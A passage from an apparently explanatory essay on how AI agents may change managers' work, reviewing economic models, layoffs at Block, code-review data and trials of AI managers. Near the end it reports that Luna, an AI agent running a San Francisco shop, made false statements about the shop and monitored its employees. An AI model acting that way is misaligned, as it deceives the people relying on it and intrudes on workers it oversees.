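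The share of human managers first doubles, then collapses because nobody pays a human solver who knows less than the AI. So if companies hired more managers in the early years of AI agents, that would be poor evidence that they will keep doing so as the agents improve.

These figures are for "autonomous" AI, which can take on problems by itself as well as give advice. It mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can use AI agents as cheap workers. In the main version of the model, the people at the very top gain from any AI that still fails on some problems but lose from one that can solve them all.

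Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, because of technical limits or regulation. This "non-autonomous" AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. A rule that allowed AI to advise but not act would therefore benefit junior staff more than their managers, whose advice the AI would partly replace. The rule would also reduce total output, since some computing power would go unused.

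The model leaves out checking and AI that manages AI, both of which matter a great deal here. It has no need for checking because it assumes everyone can see whether a problem has been solved. It also assumes all AI agents know the same things, so an AI solver could never help an AI worker, and no company employs both. Ide and Talamàs defend this second assumption by arguing that customers will choose the best model available, though they accept that weaker models could survive if they need much less computing power. Orchestrators that delegate to cheaper AI workers are already an example.

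They also assume there are always more opportunities than people and AI agents can pursue, so nobody is unemployed. In an extension to the model, computing power outgrows the opportunities, so everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the people who know more specialise in the problems it can't solve.

### If human checking stays scarce

Checking is the centre of another model. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human time for verification will limit what an economy can safely get from AI agents. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) More computing power keeps making it cheaper for AI to do a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people. In their model it equals

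expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience.

A programmer sees within moments that code doesn't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Someone who vouches for an investment carries the risk for all that time, even if reading the proposal took an afternoon. Experience helps because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. But if doubling an expert's experience halves the time she needs and triples her wage, each check costs 50% more.

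Catalini and colleagues expect people to set a company's direction, AI agents to do the work, and experts to check the results and accept liability for them. They expect most middle managers and coordinators to disappear, and think some companies may shrink to a single director with many AI agents.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Catalini and colleagues worry that fewer people will learn to check work once AI does the routine tasks that people used to practise on. In a simplified version of their model, halving the practice people get eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of a check. In the earlier example, doubling the time per check would cut a manager's span from 45 to about 24, so a company would need nearly twice as many managers. But the company may decide that checking costs more than it is worth and stop doing it. They think this is the likely result wherever companies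 don't have to pay for the damage their AI agents cause.

Experts who keep checking AI work may also be training their replacements, because developers can use every correction as an example of good judgment to train the next model. Each expert is better off taking the wage today, even if experts as a group would do better to withhold their corrections.

This model is better at explaining why checking matters than at predicting how much of it people will do. Catalini and colleagues count checking as ordinary machine work once a test can settle whether the work being checked is correct. The checking that remains is by definition the part that still needs a human, and the equations don't determine how much of it there is. They argue that AI checkers share too many blind spots with the AI agents they check. The experiments described earlier partly support this, but the paper doesn't estimate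 how often it would cause harm. It also only sketches how companies will change, and leaves the full model for later.

### When one bad task spoils the result

The models so far treat problems as separate, but the parts of a manager's job often depend on each other. A brilliant plan is worth little if the manager gives it to the wrong team. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this kind of work. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of a product is found by multiplying together the quality of each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

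A simplified example shows why this matters. A manager has three tasks, and her quality at each one equals the fraction of her day that she spends on it. If she divides the day equally, the result is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. Now she gets a machine that can do any of the tasks at a fixed quality:

| Machine's quality | Best arrangement | Result | Result without her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
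| 0.2 | The machine does one task | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | The machine does two tasks | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | The machine does two tasks | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | The machine does two tasks | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.010 |

The machine with quality 0.2 is worse than she is at every task, but it still improves the result because it lets her do the other two better. A somewhat better machine makes her more valuable, since the one task she keeps now determines the quality of much more work. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over only part of a job. They also think that job losses are usually predicted by adding up how many of a job's tasks AI could do, and that this exaggerates the losses when tasks depend on each other like this.

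This is good news for managers whose AI agents write the reports and leave them the difficult decisions. It applies less to AI that is also better at the difficult decisions. The manager in the example can do a task perfectly if she spends all day on it. If her work could reach a quality of only 0.95, a machine with a quality of 0.96 would do better without her.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

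Many people expect humans to have work however capable AI becomes, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at everything can't do everything at once, so it's still worth leaving some work to people. Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, where they compare people with ants. Humans might gain from trading with ants if the ants could do work that would otherwise take human time.

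The argument from comparative advantage is sound, but it doesn't imply that people will be managers. Suppose an AI agent can make 100 management decisions or handle 20 passengers' complaints in a day, while the railway planner can make 5 decisions or handle 10 complaints. If she handles 10 complaints, she frees the agent for half a day, in which it can make 50 decisions. If she manages instead, she makes only 5, so the railway does better when she handles complaints. People have a comparative advantage in the work where AI's lead is proportionally smallest, and an AI agent much smarter than its manager may have its largest lead in managing.

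The argument also doesn't guarantee any particular wage. By handling ten complaints, the planner saves the railway half a day of the AI agent's time. If the agent costs £100 a day to run, her work is worth at most £50 a day. If the cost falls to £10, her work is worth at most £5, which is less than she can live on and probably below the legal minimum wage.

Handing work between people and AI also costs money. Suppose a process has five steps, each of which costs £1 for an AI agent to do. A person could do the middle step for 60p, but passing her the work and passing it back cost 30p each, so the company saves 20p by leaving all five steps to the agent. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that comparative advantage can be a poor guide to who should do each step when AI performs several in a row. This applies to human review in the middle of an automated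 process.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what comparative advantage would mean in the very long run. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of that work or a continual rise in its value. Examples may include producing energy, advancing science, logistics and decision-making. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support, is "supplementary".

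Restrepo finds that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If people specialised in decisions and left the rest to AI, as comparative advantage might suggest, the number of human decisions would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage of decisions would hold the economy back. At some point it would be worth using computing power for decisions too. People could still make decisions alongside AI, but growth would no longer depend on them.

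Wages in this economy can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. They don't fall to zero, because computing power always has some other valuable use, and Restrepo finds that average wages are higher than before AGI. But nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of computing power, so workers' share of income approaches zero. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a different model, in which growth is explosive and wages stagnate in the long run. Even if average wages rise, managers' pay could fall sharply.

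Restrepo defines AI as needing no human input or guidance, so his model assumes that people don't have to oversee it. Catalini and colleagues object that AI agents nobody can check will use up resources on work that only looks valuable, so the loss of human work would matter after all. Each model's conclusions follow from its premises, and the disagreement is over whether people will be able to catch mistakes that AI can't. The experiments on human checking tested this only for AI systems slightly or moderately better than the people checking them.

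### Directing AI, or going first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, which resembles management. They compare this with factories, where machines took over most manual labour and people now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns. They also expect few real-world tasks where AI will outperform people by as much as it does in chess. If that is right, most managers will still understand enough to be useful.

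Directing AI could become a larger share of human work even as the number of human managers falls. Take a company with 90 workers and 10 managers. If AI agents replace all the workers and the company keeps 5 managers, managers rise from 10% to 100% of its human staff, although their number has halved.

Others expect managers to be among the first workers AI replaces. Lin (2026) argues this in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, an opinion piece for a United Nations University blog. Companies have layers of management because one person can coordinate only a limited number of others. Managers in each layer summarise what is happening for the layer above and pass instructions down. Every summary loses information, and managers may leave out whatever makes them look bad. An AI system that reads a company's messages, documents and code could give everybody the same up-to-date picture, so nobody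 would need managers to relay it.

Companies have tried to do without managers before. Lin describes an online retailer that replaced them with self-governing groups, after which about 18% of its staff left and the rest met constantly about who should do what. Lin thinks the company lacked a way to gather information automatically, and that AI now provides one. That is plausible, but the retailer's failure doesn't show that AI would have prevented it. Lin also accepts that hierarchy still works well in some industries, including steelmaking, traditional banking and logistics, so the railway planner may be safer than most.

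The argument is strongest for managers who mainly pass information along. An AI summary of a company's records will still leave out things nobody wrote down, such as what the mayor said about the school over lunch. Employees who know an AI system is reading their messages for the boss may also start to write them with the boss in mind. Lin's own proposal includes people with a different title who put together teams and answer personally for what those teams achieve, which is a large part of what managers do now.

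Senior managers may fare better than junior ones. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), keeping tasks together in one job can protect the person at the top while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A head of planning might keep her job and use AI for the work her deputy used to do.

People may also keep some jobs simply because others want a human to do them. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to pay extra for live theatre, handmade goods and another person's attention. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if AI did the work far better. He asks whether anyone would refuse to take a sick child to a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

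The demand for human managers depends a lot on whom they would manage. Forty nurses may want a head nurse who has worked night shifts herself and will stand up for them, but forty AI agents have no such preference. If a hospital replaced its nurses with AI agents, it would lose most of the people who wanted a human in charge. It might still keep a human manager to satisfy its patients or the law, but not necessarily one for every forty agents.

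## What has happened to managers' work so far

Economic models allow for either more or fewer human managers, so this section looks at what employers have done. Their records cover only an early stage of AI use, in which companies still supervise their AI agents and the agents are not far ahead of the people who manage them on most tasks. The records might show that managers are already losing work, but they can't show that managers would keep it if AI were much more capable.

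### Managers in the employment data

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly count that combines managers with professionals such as nurses, teachers and engineers. YCharts' *US Employed Persons* (2026) puts the total at 70.2 million in February 2026, up 0.9% from a year earlier. This count is far too broad to show what has happened to managers. If 10 million of these people had been middle managers and a tenth of them had lost their jobs over the year, growth of less than 3% in the other occupations would still have produced the 0.9% rise.

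The research company Gartner predicted that by 2026 one in five companies would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle-management roles, which implied a loss of about a tenth of such roles overall. *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports this forecast but notes that middle managers still made up a growing share of the American workforce after years of predictions that they would disappear. This long rise had apparently not ended by the spring of 2025.

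According to Yahoo Finance's *Middle managers have the jobs AI still can't do* (2026), the data company Revelio Labs found about 42% fewer postings for middle managers in late 2025 than in April 2022. But postings peaked in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a month after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. Higher rates discourage hiring with or without AI. Postings can also fall because managers stay longer in their jobs, so vacancies can drop even while managers' share of the workforce grows.

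Managers may lose work indirectly when AI replaces the people they manage. A call centre with half as many staff needs fewer supervisors, even if no AI system can supervise anyone. The Bureau has identified 18 occupations as exposed to AI. Bloomberg's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople had the largest losses. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that the fall was 1.6% excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare sector.

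No 2026 study appears to isolate AI's effect on managers' jobs from the effects of cost-cutting and higher interest rates. The closest research is *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), which used online résumés to estimate how many layers of hierarchy more than 3,100 American public companies had between 2016 and 2023. It inferred rank from how people changed jobs. If employees often move from one job to another but rarely move back, the second job probably ranks higher, and if they move in both directions, the two jobs are probably in the same layer. The average company had ten layers, and companies reduced that number after adopting AI.

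This result fits the theory that AI makes it easier to share knowledge and process information. But companies that are already reorganising may be more likely to adopt AI. The data also end before AI agents became common. And a company can remove a layer of management without employing fewer managers.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites an earlier study by Babina and colleagues, in which companies that invested in AI also became flatter, with proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. In contrast, the main finding of the 2026 version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which uses the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, is that adopting generative AI reduced junior employment. Generative AI may affect different employees than earlier AI did, or the studies' different methods may explain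 the contrast. When a company stops hiring juniors, its managers have fewer people to manage.

### Block and other companies that removed layers

On 26 February 2026 Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to about 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote in a letter to shareholders quoted by Banking Dive. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he cited these tools together with "smaller and flatter teams" and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

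There are other possible reasons for the cuts. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). It had also grown quickly, from 3,835 staff in 2019 to a peak of about 13,000 in 2023, according to Parameter, a minor financial news site. By that count, Block would still have over 50% more people after the cuts than it had in 2019. A company that had simply hired too many people would have a motive to credit AI, because investors prefer that explanation. Fortune reported that Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next day.

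Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, denied that the cuts were about bloat. She pointed to gross profit per employee, which rose from roughly $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets, according to Fortune. Most of the 2026 increase would come from having fewer employees. A gross profit of $10 billion is $1 million each for 10,000 employees but about $1.67 million each for 6,000, and Block would need 20% more gross profit to reach $2 million. Earning even the same gross profit with 40% fewer people would be impressive, but the 2026 figure is a target, and Block could hit it for a while by neglecting work that it wouldn't miss for years. The totals also don't show how many of the people who left were managers.

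A month later, Dorsey and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia explained the flatter structure in an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. According to carlotorniai's *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, a commentary on the essay, they make much the same case as Lin, that AI can route information without layers of managers. But Dorsey can try it at Block, the company he runs. If Block makes decisions as well as before without rehiring managers under another title, that will be evidence for their case.

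Other companies have made less dramatic changes. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey as examples of companies that are removing layers of middle management, merging departments and using AI agents for routine work. As with Block, it is hard to tell how much of this they would have done without AI.

Flattening should leave the remaining managers with more to do, and a survey suggests that it has. O'Reilly describes LeadDev's 2026 survey of 600 engineering leaders, a little over half of whom manage engineers or other managers. Over the previous year, 63% of them had taken on a wider area of responsibility, 29% had gained direct reports and 22% had gained teams. They reported that AI had not reduced the demands on their time. However, the survey will have mostly missed people who had lost these jobs.

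### A company that doubled its output of code

Software development is the best field for seeing what happens to human checking when AI agents produce more, because companies record every change. Developers propose changes to a program in pull requests, which other people can comment on, approve or reject before the changes become part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

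| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

So output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects, one of which could be due to chance. Developers don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request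 grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 3,100 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those months, the number that people reviewed rose from about 890 to about 2,100, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to about 990.

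Most of the extra human reviewing was also very light. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but with so many more pull requests to review, reviewers probably didn't read everything as closely as before.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and after merging AI-authored code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than to open a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or human comments may rarely have caught serious faults in the first place. The damage may also take longer to appear, for example as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

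The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an average. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

After they started using AI, the 42 managers in the study submitted about 86% more pull requests, compared with 27% to 42% more for engineers at other levels. The researchers think AI lets managers who had written little code contribute more. This is good for those managers if it makes them more useful, but less good if they have time to code because the company needs less managing. The researchers did not measure how the managers spent the rest of their day.

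Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for those with signs of AI use was about 8 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests were detectable, so AI probably explains only part of the difference.

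### Whether human review is the bottleneck

If people can't review code as quickly as AI agents write it, finished software should increase much less than code does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, AI agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently.

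| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. To measure how severe these bottlenecks are, they estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between what AI produces and the human work that follows. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

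A simplified example with equal weights shows how restrictive that is. Let *A* be the amount AI produces and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output equals

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI work could raise it by only 26%. Doubling both *A* and *H* would double output. If most industries worked like this, people doing the remaining human tasks would have little to fear. But Demirer and colleagues calculated the 0.25 from the shrinking gains they want to explain, so it is not separate evidence that people cause the gains to shrink.

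Some of the shrinkage can't be due to reviewers. The biggest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, is between lines of code and commits, and developers normally commit code before anyone else looks at it. AI may write longer programs, or developers may put more lines into each commit. Review comes between pull requests and releases, but a team that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more changes into each version. In that case, the number of releases would understate how much the software had improved.

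Lack of demand may matter too. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new products since mid-2025 across four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. But total use of new products in their first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. These products had already passed any review they would get, so faster reviewing would not have helped them. Either many of them were not very good or users need more time to find them.

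He and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a bottleneck at review. After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to completion, even when the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company routed some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of hiring enough reviewers to restore the old workload. Human review was therefore scarce, but its scarcity gave reviewers less job security than one might expect, because the company could decide to do without them.

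Farach's model assumes that each worker brings a manager some minimum of consequential decisions that AI can't make for her, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. Like a fixed time for checking, this minimum limits how many people she can manage, however good AI becomes at routine coordination. Farach assumed the minimum rather than measuring it. At the company He and colleagues studied, it had fallen to zero for about a third of pull requests, though few of those were probably as consequential as a contested story.

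Even where people still review the work, the reviewers need not be managers. At software companies, developers do much of the reviewing. They could have understood most of these changes if they had taken the time, so they were short of attention rather than ability.

### AI systems that manage people

A few companies have put AI in charge of people. BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes an early trial at Student Marketing Agency, a Canadian company whose employees work flexible hours from home. The AI manager, made by a company called Inspira, helped them plan their schedules, reminded them of deadlines and recorded their hours. Inspira and academics from three American universities divided 27 people into three groups:

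| Manager | Success in getting staff to plan their day in advance | Success in getting staff to log in on time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 44% |
| AI | 44% | 42% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

The 72% is very weak evidence for keeping a human manager beside the AI one. If the groups were equal in size, each had nine people, and one person changing from never planning to always planning would move a group's rate by 11 points. Having two managers barely affected whether people logged in on time. Inspira was also testing its own product. HR Daily Advisor describes what appears to be the same trial but gives different planning rates, 74% with the AI manager and 60% with the human one. The two accounts may cover different periods or measures, but until somebody explains the discrepancy, neither set of numbers deserves much weight.

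Reminding people to plan their day is also one of the easier parts of management. Staff may care more about who their manager is when she assigns unpopular work or punishes them. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2025) summarises research in which workers trusted AI managers much less than human ones, even when both made the same decisions. In one of the studies, 400 American employees imagined delivering food for a company with a fixed system of pay and monitoring. Half read that their boss was an AI system, and half that it was a human regional manager. People might feel differently after a year with a real boss, but distrust of this kind would give companies a reason to keep human managers for human staff.

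In April 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the Project Vend shop, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna posted job adverts, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles stock, prices and suppliers, while the human staff greet customers and restock shelves.

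Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about the shop, monitored its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. An AI system wrote that summary, so it needs checking. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

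The shop shows that an AI agent can carry out many of a manager's tasks, but a single shop with no comparable human-run one can't show how well it does them. Andon Labs also kept some of the manager's job. It chose the goal, and its co-founder told Fortune that it formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired, with full legal protection and guaranteed pay. Andon Labs would therefore owe them their wages even if Luna lost all the money.
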